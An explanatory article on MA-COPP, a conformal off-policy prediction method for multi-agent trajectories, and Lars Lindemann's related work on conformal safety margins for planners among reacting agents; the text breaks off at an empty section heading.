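# Conformal off-policy prediction for multi-agent systems, and Lars Lindemann's work on agents that react

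## Why do predictions of other agents fail when a vehicle changes its policy, and who has worked on this?

A self-driving car plans its path using forecasts of where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The forecasts usually come from a neural network trained on recorded traffic, and engineers use further recordings to estimate how large its errors tend to be. All of these recordings were made while the car drove in a particular way. When it drives differently, the people around it react differently, and both the forecasts and the error estimates can become inaccurate. Off-policy prediction is the problem of predicting what would happen under one policy, or way of driving, using data recorded under another.

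Suppose a car has always approached a certain crossing slowly. In the recordings, a pedestrian steps out and walks across at an even pace, so the network learns to forecast an even walk. A software update then makes the car accelerate through gaps. The pedestrian now hesitates, jumps back or runs the last few metres, but the network still forecasts an even walk. Its errors grow even though the network hasn't changed and the pedestrian is as cautious as before.

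The car in this example is the ego agent, meaning the agent the engineers control. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, possibly at random, based on what it observes. The behavioural policy is the one the ego agent followed while the data was recorded, and the target policy is the new one. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) point out that trying a new policy on the real system to collect new data may be too risky or unethical. Their method, MA-COPP (multi-agent conformal off-policy prediction), therefore uses only data recorded under the behavioural policy.

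The pedestrian at the crossing follows the same policy throughout, π(a | x), which gives the probability of action a in situation x. Under the old software x was nearly always "slow car, ten metres away", and under the new software it is often "fast car, ten metres away", so the pedestrian acts differently under the same policy. This can also affect other agents, since a cyclist who never looks at the car may brake for the pedestrian who jumped back. Kuipers and colleagues work on this case, in which a change in the ego agent's policy shifts the predictions for every agent even though the other agents' policies stay the same.

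Prediction is a different and harder problem if people change π itself. Suppose that after a month the locals learn that the updated cars always brake in the end, and begin to step out in front of them. Recordings from before the update contain no evidence about this new rule, and MA-COPP does not try to cover it. If π stays the same, the old data are still usable, provided that the old car sometimes accelerated and the recordings show how people responded.

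### How conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a way of putting a region around a forecast so that the region contains the truth with a chosen probability. It treats the predictor as a black box and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The control theorist Lars Lindemann has built much of his recent work on it, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses for autonomous systems. For the pedestrian it works like this:

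1. Train a predictor on one part of the recordings. From the pedestrian's path so far, it forecasts a position two seconds ahead.
2. Set aside other recordings that played no part in the training, say 99 encounters. These are the calibration data.
3. Give each of the 99 encounters a nonconformity score, a number for how far the outcome lay from its prediction. The simplest choice here is the distance in metres between the forecast position and the real one.
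4. Sort the scores and read off the critical value. With K scores and a permitted failure probability δ, it is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% coverage δ is 0.05, and 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the critical value is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. Suppose that it is 1.2 metres.
5. At the next encounter, draw a circle of radius 1.2 metres around the forecast position. That circle is the prediction region.

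The radius is the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration errors because of how a new error would rank among them. The new encounter adds a hundredth error. If all hundred come from the same process, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth, so (ties aside) it has a 95/100 chance of being among the 95 smallest. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old 99. The argument holds even for a bad predictor, though its large errors produce a large circle. However, 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration encounters, and with fewer the formula returns an infinite radius.

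Coverage, the share of cases in which the region contains the true outcome, is an average taken partly over random draws of the calibration sample. The coverage of a circle built from any one sample therefore varies around 95%. The beta distribution that Lindemann and colleagues give for this variation implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration encounters and about 0.7 with 999.

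Coverage also averages over kinds of encounter. If one pedestrian in ten is a running child, a circle that contains 99% of the adults but only 59% of the children still has 95% coverage overall. Lindemann and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee coverage separately for every input without further assumptions. This seems to me a serious limit for a carmaker even before any policy changes, since the rare encounters are often the ones that matter.

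The argument about ranks assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the 99 old encounters and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging process are exchangeable. After a policy change, the new encounter comes from a different process than the other 99, so exchangeability fails and the new encounter is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Statisticians call this difference between the process used for calibration and the one met in use a distribution shift.

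Suppose the new driving style doubles every forecast error, and the 70th smallest of the old errors was 0.6 metres. The 1.2-metre circle then covers only encounters whose error would have been under 0.6 metres before, so its coverage drops from 95% to about 70%. Collecting more data under the old policy would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old errors.

### A planner that assumes nobody reacts

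Prediction regions become useful for driving once a planner uses them. Lindemann, Cleaveland, Shim and Pappas put them into a model predictive controller in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022; journal version 2023). Such a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then replans from new observations.

The planner treats the regions as a constraint. If the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian and the critical value is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 2.2 metres from the pedestrian's forecast position. The real gap is then at least 1 metre whenever the pedestrian is within 1.2 metres of that position. If the regions hold jointly over all time steps with probability at least 1 − δ, and the planner can find a plan that meets the constraint at every step, the whole trip is safe with at least that probability.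 In a simulation, a mobile robot steered around three pedestrians, and replanning at each step let it take a less cautious path than a plan fixed at the start.

The 2023 planner gets a guarantee that holds over all time steps jointly by dividing the failure probability among them. A 5% failure probability over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each, which raises the minimum number of calibration paths from 19 to 399. The division also makes the regions larger than necessary. In a simulation of pedestrians over 20 steps, Lindemann and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage and got 99.4%. Matthew Cleaveland, Insup Lee, George Pappas and Lindemann avoid the division with a later score, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. The score is the largest weighted error across the time steps, so each path gets a single number. Regions built from such a score had 94.6% coverage in the same simulation, with less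 area.

The planner's guarantee also assumes that the other agents' paths come from one unknown but fixed distribution, whatever the ego agent does. The pedestrian at the crossing violates this assumption. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge this in the survey, but argue that the violation is often mild. A car that keeps wide margins has little effect on how others move, so they do not expect the guarantee to degrade dramatically. That is plausible for a robot that keeps its distance from people, but much less so for a car in dense traffic, which can't merge unless another driver yields.

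The survey also lists ways to handle this shift in distribution. A result by Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors bounds the loss of coverage by a quantity that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions, but using the bound requires some knowledge of that distance. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction region so that coverage holds under any shift up to a stated size, but for large shifts the region can become infinite. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the region after each prediction, depending on whether the region contained the outcome, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. Lindemann's later paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025), presents a method for agents that react to the vehicle.

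### Who did what

Tom Kuipers, Milad Kazemi and Nicola Paoletti of King's College London developed MA-COPP with Renukanandan Tumu, Shuo Yang and Rahul Mangharam of the University of Pennsylvania, and published it at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. Kuipers and Tumu contributed equally, and Lindemann was not an author. Earlier conformal methods for off-policy prediction dealt with a single agent and a single number, such as a reward, whereas MA-COPP predicts the paths of all agents together.

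Lindemann is connected to the method through earlier papers. He was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania from 2020 to 2022, in what is now Tumu, Yang and Mangharam's department. The university's xLab, whose team includes Mangharam, lists a 2023 paper on motion prediction with physical constraints and a 2024 paper on the shape of conformal regions, both of which Lindemann wrote with Tumu, Mangharam and others. He also wrote a 2023 paper with Yang, Pappas and Mangharam on safe control with unreliable sensors.

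MA-COPP's most direct link to Lindemann's work is its nonconformity score, which Kuipers and five co-authors credit to a paper by Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann. Cleaveland and co-authors chose the score's weights by optimisation, whereas Kuipers and colleagues use a simple rule that gives less weight to errors further in the future. The treatment of the policy change is Kuipers and colleagues' own work.

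Lindemann is now Assistant Professor for Algorithmic Systems Theory at ETH Zürich, in the Automatic Control Laboratory, after two years at the University of Southern California. In the survey, he and his co-authors say they aim to verify and control autonomous systems that contain learned components, with practical safety guarantees. By "practical" they mean that the methods scale to complex systems, carry formal guarantees and are easy for a newcomer to understand and extend. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, tutorial slides that share the survey's title, Lindemann and Deshmukh ask whether statistical tools can support formal reasoning about the safety of such systems. Lindemann also gave a talk titled *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction* to the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series on AI with quantitative safety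 guarantees.

Lindemann and colleagues cite MA-COPP in only two sentences of their survey, both in a review of related work. They first list it among recent studies of multi-agent control. They then group it with two single-agent methods and describe all three as computing prediction intervals for a controller's value function, which is its expected long-run reward. That description does not fit MA-COPP well, because MA-COPP outputs a region for the future paths of every agent.

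## How does MA-COPP predict all agents' paths under a policy that has never been run?

MA-COPP gives each old recording a weight so that the weighted recordings can stand in for recordings of the new policy. A recording counts for more if the car drove in it much as the new software would. This kind of weighting existed before MA-COPP, and Kuipers and colleagues extend it to the whole paths of several agents at once.

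The setting has K agents that move in discrete time steps up to step T. From here on, K is the number of agents and n is the number of calibration recordings. The state x_t contains all agents' positions, velocities and so on at step t. At each step, every agent draws an action from its policy given x_t, without knowing the others' current draws, and then moves partly at random. The engineers observe a prefix, the states from step 1 to step H. The ego agents follow the behavioural policy πᵇ up to step H and the target policy π* after it. All other agents keep their policies throughout.

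The engineers know πᵇ and π*, but not the other agents' policies or the laws by which anything moves. They have recordings made under πᵇ, which contain all states and the ego agents' actions. From these they must build a region C, depending on the prefix, such that

P(x_{H+1}, …, x_T lies in C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted failure probability and P refers to the process under the target policy. C is a joint prediction region, so one agent outside it at one step counts as a failure.

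### Weighting the old encounters

The weighting comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It uses the density ratio w(x, y), which is how much more likely the situation x with the outcome y is under the new process than under the old one. In ordinary conformal prediction each of the 99 old encounters at the crossing, and the new one, counts for 1/100. In the weighted version, old encounter i counts for

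p_i = w(x_i, y_i) / (W + w(x, y)), where W = w(x_1, y_1) + … + w(x_n, y_n),

and the new encounter counts for w(x, y) / (W + w(x, y)). Nobody knows the new encounter's score yet, so the method treats it as infinite. To find the critical value, one goes up the sorted scores and adds their shares until the sum reaches 1 − δ.

To see why this works, suppose all hundred encounters are shuffled and we don't know which one is new. If the policy had not changed, each would be equally likely to be the new one. After a policy change, an encounter with ratio 4 is four times as likely to be the new one as an encounter with ratio 1. The probability density of the whole set with encounter i as the new one is the product of all hundred old densities, times w(x_i, y_i). The product of the old densities is the same whichever encounter is new, so it cancels and leaves the shares above. The new score is therefore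 at or below the weighted critical value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. When they skewed the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

If all 99 old encounters at the crossing and the new one have weight 1, the total is 100 and the critical value is the 95th smallest error, as before. If the new encounter has weight 4 instead, the total is 103, and 95% of that is 97.85, so the critical value rises to the 98th smallest error. At weight 5, the critical value is the 99th smallest error, which is the largest. Above a weight of about 5.2, the 99 old errors make up less than 95% of the total, so the critical value is infinite and the prediction is true but useless because the region is unbounded.

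In general, the region stays bounded only while the new encounter's weight is at most Wδ/(1 − δ), which is W/19 for 95% coverage. More calibration data raise this limit because the density ratio averages 1 over the old process, so W grows roughly in proportion to n. With 999 encounters, the limit is about 52.

Uneven weights reduce the benefit of a large calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 90 of the 99 encounters had weight 0.3 and the other nine had weight 8, W would still be 99, but the effective sample size would be only about 17. Coverage would then vary more from one calibration sample to the next.

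### Why every outcome needs its own check

In the wing-section test, only the distribution of inputs changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The weight then depends on x alone, so each x has one critical value. A policy change after step H instead leaves the distribution of the prefix x unchanged and changes the distribution of the outcome y that follows it. The weight therefore depends on y, which is what we are trying to predict.

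Suppose an even walk across the road has weight 0.9 and a jump back has weight 4. The even walk belongs to the region if its distance from the forecast is at most the 95th smallest error, and the jump back if its distance is at most the 98th. Because the critical value depends on the outcome, the region is no longer a circle with one radius. Finding it requires computing the weight of each conceivable outcome, looking up the critical value for that weight, and comparing it with the outcome's distance from the forecast.

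Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, did this for one agent making one decision with a numerical outcome. They tested 100 equally spaced outcome values and used the interval containing those that passed. In a simulation with a 90% target, their method covered 91% under the largest policy change, compared with 85% for ordinary conformal prediction, and its intervals were about 11% longer. They had to estimate the weights from a learned model of how outcomes depend on actions, and they prove that this lowers coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error.

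Checking a grid of 100 values takes little computation when the prediction is one number. But in one of Kuipers and colleagues' tests, the region covers two coordinates for each of three agents over 12 steps, or 72 numbers. A grid with 100 values for each number has 10¹⁴⁴ candidates. Checking only some paths and drawing a boundary around those that pass doesn't help much, because the region would leave out acceptable paths that nobody tried.

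In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (2022), Zhang, Shi and Luo avoid the problem by discarding data. For each recorded decision, they draw an action from a specially built policy and keep the record only if the two actions match. They build this policy so that outcomes in the remaining records follow the target policy, which leaves only a covariate shift. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) also keeps only records whose action matches the new policy's, and makes the weights slightly conservative to avoid going through every outcome. Matching leaves few records when there are many steps. If half the records matched at each decision, only one in 4,096 would remain after twelve decisions. Zhang and colleagues call this the "curse of horizon", and their method also requires a discrete set of actions.

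### Reducing the ratio to the car's own choices

MA-COPP needs the density ratio of a whole path, which doesn't depend on how pedestrians decide, something the engineers don't know. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) had already worked out most of the reasoning for a single agent. The probability of a history is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The world responds in the same way under both policies, so the probabilities of its responses cancel in the ratio.

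Foffano and colleagues predict only the total reward, though, and many histories can lead to the same total. They therefore have to estimate the weight of a reward as an average over histories, which becomes hard over long horizons. When the policies differ, the ratio is close to zero for most histories and huge for a few, and a neural network trained on such ratios tends to learn to output zero.

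Kuipers and colleagues get rid of the average by predicting more than they need. They add the ego agents' actions to the sequence, so that a candidate outcome now contains the future states of all agents and the future actions of the ego agents. With one ego agent, the ratio for such a candidate is

w = ∏ π*(a_t | x_t) / πᵇ(a_t | x_t),

where the product runs over the predicted steps. (With several ego agents it runs over them as well.) The engineers know both policies, so they can compute this exactly.

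Since the pedestrian's policy hasn't changed, one only needs to count how much more often the car makes the choices that lead to a jump. If the candidate left out the actions, one would have to sum over all the action sequences that could have produced the same states, which requires the unknown laws of motion.

MA-COPP uses the actions only to build the region, then drops them. Proposition 1 states that this cannot lower coverage, because if a path and its actions together lie in the original region, the path alone lies in the region that remains.

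The score is the largest time-weighted forecast error along the path, and it does not depend on the actions either. Kuipers and colleagues rescale each coordinate and, at each future step, measure the distance between the forecast and actual positions of all agents together. They divide this distance by the number of steps ahead and take the maximum over the steps. An error of 3 units six steps ahead counts the same as an error of 0.5 units one step ahead. With a single critical value c, the region is a tube around the forecast whose radius is c at the first step, 2c at the second, and so on.

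### One critical value for all paths

Each candidate path still has its own ratio and so its own critical value. MA-COPP replaces all these ratios with the largest ratio of any path in the exact region.

Proposition 2 shows that the new region contains the exact one. Raising the new encounter's weight moves probability from the old scores to the infinite one, so the critical value can rise but never fall, and any path that passed the test with its own weight still passes. In the 99-encounter example, an even walk with weight 0.9 had to be within the 95th smallest error. If the largest ratio in the region is 4, every path only has to be within the 98th. The exact region has coverage of at least 1 − δ, so the larger region does too. Because there is only one critical value, MA-COPP can write the region as a tube without listing candidates.

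The largest ratio can grow quickly. In one of Kuipers and colleagues' simulations, particles choose among five actions, which are left, right, up, down and nothing. The old policy takes the action its network prefers 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. In the mildest change they test, the new policy goes down 10% of the time whatever the network prefers, and otherwise acts like the old one. When the network prefers another action, the probability of going down rises from 0.025 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.1225, a ratio of 4.9. Two such moves give a ratio of 24. With the 99 encounters, the region stays bounded for one such move but not for two. With 999 equally weighted encounters, the limit is about 52, so the region stays bounded for two moves, but three give a ratio of 118 and make it unbounded.

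### Finding the largest ratio

Finding the largest ratio exactly would require searching the space of paths, which MA-COPP is meant to avoid, so Kuipers and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They use the old recordings to learn a model of how the agents move and how the non-ego agents act. They then run the new policy in this model from each observed prefix (25 times per prefix in the particle simulation) and discard the simulated paths that fail a conformal test. Their estimate is the largest ratio among the remaining paths.

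In *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, a 2025 talk, Paoletti describes this as searching over one number instead of high-dimensional outputs. This is much easier because of Proposition 3. Suppose the simulation finds one acceptable path with ratio 4. The region built from that ratio contains every path in the exact region whose ratio is 4 or less, including those the simulation never produced. The proof is the same as for Proposition 2, restricted to these paths.

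The simulation can underestimate the maximum ratio but can't overestimate it, because every simulated path that passes the test is in the exact region, however unrealistic the path may be. If the simulation misses paths with higher ratios, the region may be too small. The coverage guarantee applies to the region built from the true maximum, and Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge that the region their algorithm returns may fall short of the target coverage.

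Even a search that found the true maximum could leave the region unbounded. A path whose own ratio exceeds the limit has an infinite critical value, so the exact region includes it no matter how far it lies from the forecast. If even one such path is possible, the true maximum also exceeds the limit, and the region built from it is unbounded. In the particle simulation, twelve downward moves in a row against the network's preference would have a ratio of 4.9¹², or about 190 million. A bounded region would then need calibration weights that add up to about 3.6 billion. For a policy change like this, the theorem is correct but gives no usable region, and MA-COPP's bounded regions depend on the simulation missing such improbable paths.

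This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the new policy almost never produces those paths either. Kuipers and colleagues do not prove a bound on the lost coverage, but the rank argument behind conformal prediction suggests one. If the learned model were perfect, the real path and the 25 simulated ones would come from the same distribution. The chance that the real path lies in the exact region and has a higher ratio than every accepted simulated path would then be at most 1/26, or 3.8%, so coverage would be at least about 91% when the target is 95%. With 99 simulated paths it would be at least 94%, though a longer search also finds higher ratios, which makes the regions larger. Errors in the learned model would weaken these bounds by an unknown amount.

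*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids estimating the ratio by changing the new policy. It limits how far the new policy's probabilities may rise above the old policy's, and engineers choose the limit. The drawback is that the system runs a compromise between the two policies.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The ego agents' old policy must have been random, with probabilities that the engineers can compute. If the old software always braked ten metres from a pedestrian, accelerating there had probability zero, and the ratio for a path in which the new software accelerates would divide by zero. Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the policy's output, which makes every action possible. However, engineers have to add the noise while the car is recording the data, not afterwards. This looks like the hardest condition for a carmaker to meet, because test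 cars would occasionally have to do things near pedestrians that the planner didn't choose.

The old policy must also take the new policy's likely actions reasonably often, since a nonzero probability isn't enough. If the old policy took an action once in a million times and the new one takes it once in ten, the ratio for that single step is 100,000. Taufiq and colleagues note the same limitation in their method, which can't estimate the weights reliably when the two policies overlap little.

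The other agents' policies have to stay fixed because their factors only cancel if they are the same in both processes.

The formal guarantee covers a car that switches policy at the moment of prediction. The car drives under the old policy up to step H, so the prefixes look like those in the recordings. Once the new software has been driving for a minute, the prefixes also come from the new policy, and the car may be in situations that were rare in the old data. One could extend the product of action probabilities back over those earlier steps, but each added step can increase the largest ratio and so enlarge the prediction region.

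## How well did MA-COPP work in tests, and could it be used for driving?

Kuipers and colleagues tested MA-COPP in two simulations, one of cooperating particles and one of racing cars, and aimed for 95% coverage in both. They compared it with two versions of standard conformal prediction. The first used calibration data from the old policy, much as a carmaker might update its software but keep the old safety margins. The second used calibration data from the new policy. Nobody would have that data before running the new policy, so this version is an ideal baseline that shows what a method could do if the data were available.

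### Particles that cover landmarks

The particle simulation comes from PettingZoo, a software library for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Three agents move on a plane with three fixed circular landmarks and must together cover all the landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees the others' positions with some noise but not their velocities. If the ego agent moves towards a different landmark, the other two have reason to change course, so the test includes the kind of reaction MA-COPP is meant to handle.

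Kuipers and colleagues raised the new policy's bias, which is its probability of going down regardless of the network's output, from 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. They generated 3,200 prefixes of nine time steps and used half for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing. They simulated 25 continuations of each prefix under each policy and predicted the agents' paths over 8 or 12 steps. The prediction regions for 12 steps have 72 dimensions.

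Standard conformal prediction already failed at a bias of 0.1, and it lost up to 20% coverage. MA-COPP kept 95% coverage until the bias reached 0.2. Beyond that it fell short too, but by far less, because the search missed paths with high density ratios. Kuipers and colleagues repeated the search using the simulator's true laws of motion instead of the learned model, and concluded that the learned model was good enough for the purpose.

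With 12-step predictions, the prediction region was unbounded for 1% of test points at a bias of 0.1, 5% at 0.15 and 6.6% at 0.2. Unbounded regions always count as covering the true outcome, but they raise the measured coverage only slightly. If coverage at a bias of 0.2 was exactly 95%, the bounded regions alone covered 94.6%. Unbounded regions would matter more for a car, which at that bias would have no usable forecast in about one encounter out of fifteen and would need some other way to stay safe.

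Only 5.1% of the regions were unbounded, which is puzzlingly few. At a bias of 0.3, a downward move has a density ratio of 12.7 when the network prefers another move, and any other move at such a step has a ratio of 0.7. If the network never preferred to go down, a typical 12-step path would include about four downward moves and have a ratio of about 1,500. Any ratio above roughly 1,050 would make the region unbounded, even if all 25 continuations of each of the 800 calibration prefixes counted as calibration data. MA-COPP uses the largest ratio it finds, so nearly every region should then have been unbounded. Kuipers and colleagues don't discuss this. Perhaps the network often preferred to go down anyway, or its own choices were already fairly random. Either would mean that the two policies were more alike than the bias suggests.

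### Three cars on a track

The racing test uses the F1TENTH simulator, which models race cars one-tenth of full size. The ego car races two opponents, which drive at 95% of its speed along preset lines parallel to the centre of the track. The ego car's line would take it into the opponents, so a collision-avoidance algorithm steers it around them. The ego car takes a random action 20% of the time under the old policy and 30% to 70% of the time under the new policies.

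Kuipers and colleagues generated 5,077 prefixes and used 1,270 for calibration and 1,269 for testing. They predicted the positions of all three cars over the next four time steps, which gives 24 dimensions. The table shows coverage, with the average critical value in brackets.

| Random actions under the new policy | Standard, old-policy data | Standard, new-policy data (ideal) | MA-COPP |
|---|---|---|---|
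| 30% | 94.26% (1.692) | 94.22% (1.689) | 95.02% (1.742) |
| 40% | 94.32% (1.692) | 94.45% (1.701) | 94.94% (1.738) |
| 50% | 93.92% (1.692) | 94.24% (1.714) | 94.78% (1.754) |
| 60% | 93.79% (1.692) | 94.39% (1.731) | 95.23% (1.796) |
| 70% | 92.99% (1.692) | 94.16% (1.766) | 95.51% (1.867) |

The policy change reduced coverage only slightly here. At 30% random actions, standard prediction had the same coverage with the old data as with the new. At 70% it was 2 percentage points below the target, but the ideal baseline was also 0.8 points below, so the policy change accounts for only about 1.2 points. MA-COPP covered more than the ideal baseline in every row because its regions were larger. At the largest shift, its critical value was 6% above the ideal one and 10% above the standard one. These modest increases are good evidence that MA-COPP need not enlarge its regions much when the shift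 is mild, but weak evidence that it can correct predictions that would otherwise fail badly.

The short horizon may be one reason for the small effect. The simulator runs at 100 steps per second, so if each prediction step is one simulator step, the forecast reaches 0.04 seconds ahead. A car at its top speed of 6 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time. A short horizon also keeps the density ratio down. If the random actions come from the same distribution under both policies, each one multiplies the ratio by 3.5 at the largest shift. Four in a row give a ratio of 150, and twelve would give 3.4 million.

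The opponents also follow preset lines, so they seem to have little or no way to react to the ego car. This removes most of the problem that MA-COPP was built for, so only the particle test gives much evidence about how it handles reactions. The racing search was also easier because it drew its simulated paths from the true process rather than from a learned model.

To save space, Kuipers and colleagues left out the results for shifts so large that the density ratio explodes. This is a pity, because an engineer deciding whether to use MA-COPP would most want to know where it stops working.

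It would also have helped to compare MA-COPP with a simpler method, which simulates the new policy in a learned model and calibrates on the simulated paths. Kuipers and colleagues reasonably warn that a model learned from old data may be unreliable under the new policy, but MA-COPP already needs such a model for its search. Without testing the simpler method, we can't tell how much the weighting adds.

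Neither simulation included human drivers or a planner that acted on the predicted regions. Using the regions to decide where a car drives would create a circular dependency, because the car's policy would depend on the regions, but that policy must be known before MA-COPP can compute them. The 2024 tests avoid this problem because the ego agent ignores the predictions.

### What a carmaker would need

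When Paoletti presented MA-COPP at Oxford in November 2025, he again justified off-policy prediction by pointing to the danger of trying a new policy on a real system. His slides show the coverage from both simulations but not the critical values or the share of unbounded regions.

This motive partly conflicts with the need for overlap between the two policies, because a carmaker that considers an action too dangerous to try will have no data on it. The method is better suited to a new policy that makes more frequent use of actions the old one took occasionally.

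The recordings would have to include each action the car took and the probability with which it chose that action. Engineers would also need to work out how likely the new software would have been to choose the same action, which probably means replaying the stored sensor data through it. Recording only positions isn't enough if the car acted on anything else. For example, if the old planner mostly went first when its camera showed the pedestrian waving it through, position data alone would make going first look safer than it is, and no weighting based on positions could correct this.

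The overlap between the policies is a harder problem. A typical planner computes the action it considers best and takes it, so its policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose engineers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the acceleration that each planner chooses, and the new planner wants to accelerate harder than the old one by an amount d. After m steps under the new policy, the median density ratio is

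exp(m d² / 2σ²).

With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.3 metres per second squared, the median ratio is 90 after one step and about 3 × 10¹⁹ after ten, so no realistic amount of calibration data would keep the region bounded. Raising the noise to σ = 1 metre per second squared would lower the median ratio to about 4 after thirty steps, or three seconds at ten steps per second. But the car would then lurch ten times a second, so few carmakers would collect data that way.

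It may be more practical to randomise only a few decisions. The old planner could choose once per encounter, going first in 10% of suitable gaps and yielding in the rest, and leave the driving to a controller that both versions share. If the new planner goes first in half of these gaps, the density ratio is 5 for going and about 0.56 for yielding. The ratio doesn't depend on how long the manoeuvre lasts, because the two policies are identical after the choice. With these ratios, 99 calibration encounters would normally be just enough for a bounded region. Kuipers and colleagues did not test this, and it would only work for updates that change which manoeuvre the car chooses, not how it carries out the manoeuvre.

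Other road users would also have to keep behaving by the same rules as in the data, which becomes less plausible the longer they are exposed to the new driving style. The data would therefore go out of date at some point, and MA-COPP would not detect when. A carmaker would have to keep checking the coverage on the road.

This suggests a limited role for MA-COPP in driving. It could help screen a software update before the first road test, if the update changes how often the software makes a few choices that the old version already made at random. I don't expect it to supply the safety margins for a whole new planner.

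### Work since 2024

MA-COPP appears to have no published extension from 2025 or 2026 and no reported use on a real vehicle. Besides MA-COPP, xLab's page lists only one multi-agent conformal project, a later one that takes a different approach.

That project is *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), which shares two authors with MA-COPP. It adjusts the size of the region after each observed outcome and periodically refits its shape to recent errors. A change of policy can make errors larger in only one direction, and adjusting size alone would then make the region larger than necessary in the others. In robotic tests that included changes in agents' policies, AdaptNC maintained its target coverage with smaller regions than methods that adjust only the size. But it needs observed outcomes under the new policy, and it is designed for coverage over the long run. MA-COPP is meant to give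 a region before the first encounter, so AdaptNC does not replace it.

Other researchers cite MA-COPP mainly to distinguish their own work from it. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) place it among methods that don't allow other agents' policies to change, and say that their own method lets agents respond to the ego agent. MA-COPP also covers agents that respond, as long as they follow the same policy, so the two methods differ less than this description suggests. Binny and Dixit's two-agent simulation keeps the other agent's planner fixed. Only their three-agent simulation, where every agent plans with its own conformal safety margins, changes the other agents' rules in a way that MA-COPP excludes.

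Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams of robots whose safety margins affect how the whole team moves. They point out that MA-COPP's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. They want one that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the particular sample the engineers have. Neither they nor Binny and Dixit include MA-COPP in their experiments, so the evidence for it still comes from the two simulations in the original paper. Cherenson and Panagou instead build on *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), which Lindemann co-wrote. Its method collects new data after each policy change.

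## How does Lindemann's own method keep a plan safe when others react to it?

Lindemann and his co-authors enlarge the prediction region until it also covers what the other agents might do in response to the car's plan, whereas MA-COPP reweights old recordings. The hard part is working out how much to add, because the region must be large enough to be safe but still leave the car somewhere to drive.

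### Guessing the size of the shift

An early attempt is Mayank Prashar's master's thesis, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), written at Delft University of Technology with Lindemann as daily supervisor. It uses robust conformal prediction to cover any distribution shift up to a size ε, measured by the KL divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over outcomes of the new process, and it is zero when the old and new processes are the same.

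A shift of limited size can lower coverage only so far. If a region covers a share β of outcomes under the old process, with β above 1 − δ, it still covers at least 1 − δ under the new one provided that

(1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/β) + δ ln(δ/(1 − β)) ≥ ε.

To get 80% coverage with plenty of calibration data, the region must reach the 90th percentile of the old errors if ε is 0.044, and the 99th if ε is 0.43.

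Nobody knows ε before the other drivers react, so Prashar's planner estimates it with a rule of thumb. It divides the old errors by 1 − 0.2 exp(−d²/128), where d is the distance to the ego car in metres, which makes them 25% larger for a vehicle right beside the car and 14% larger at 8 metres. The planner computes ε by comparing the enlarged errors with the old ones. It then enlarges the region only for vehicles that have recently strayed unusually far from their forecasts.

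Prashar tested this in BITS, a traffic simulator whose vehicles imitate recorded human driving. The runs started from 100 recorded scenes, and Prashar varied the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% to create a shift. The target was 80% coverage.

| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Time steps in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann's 2023 planner | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
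| Prashar's planner | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Always assuming a large shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

The planner with the highest coverage failed most often, because its large regions blocked the road and the car frequently drove off the road. Prashar's planner did better by adding a margin only where it seemed necessary, but it fell short of the target, and its guarantee depends on a distance formula whose two parameters Prashar chose by hand. The random speed changes also caused much of the shift, so the test gives little evidence that the formula captures how drivers react to the ego car.

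Lindemann returned to robust conformal prediction in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses synthetic calibration data to handle changes in the environment, such as denser traffic, and leaves reactions to the ego agent for future work.

### Adding a margin before each new plan

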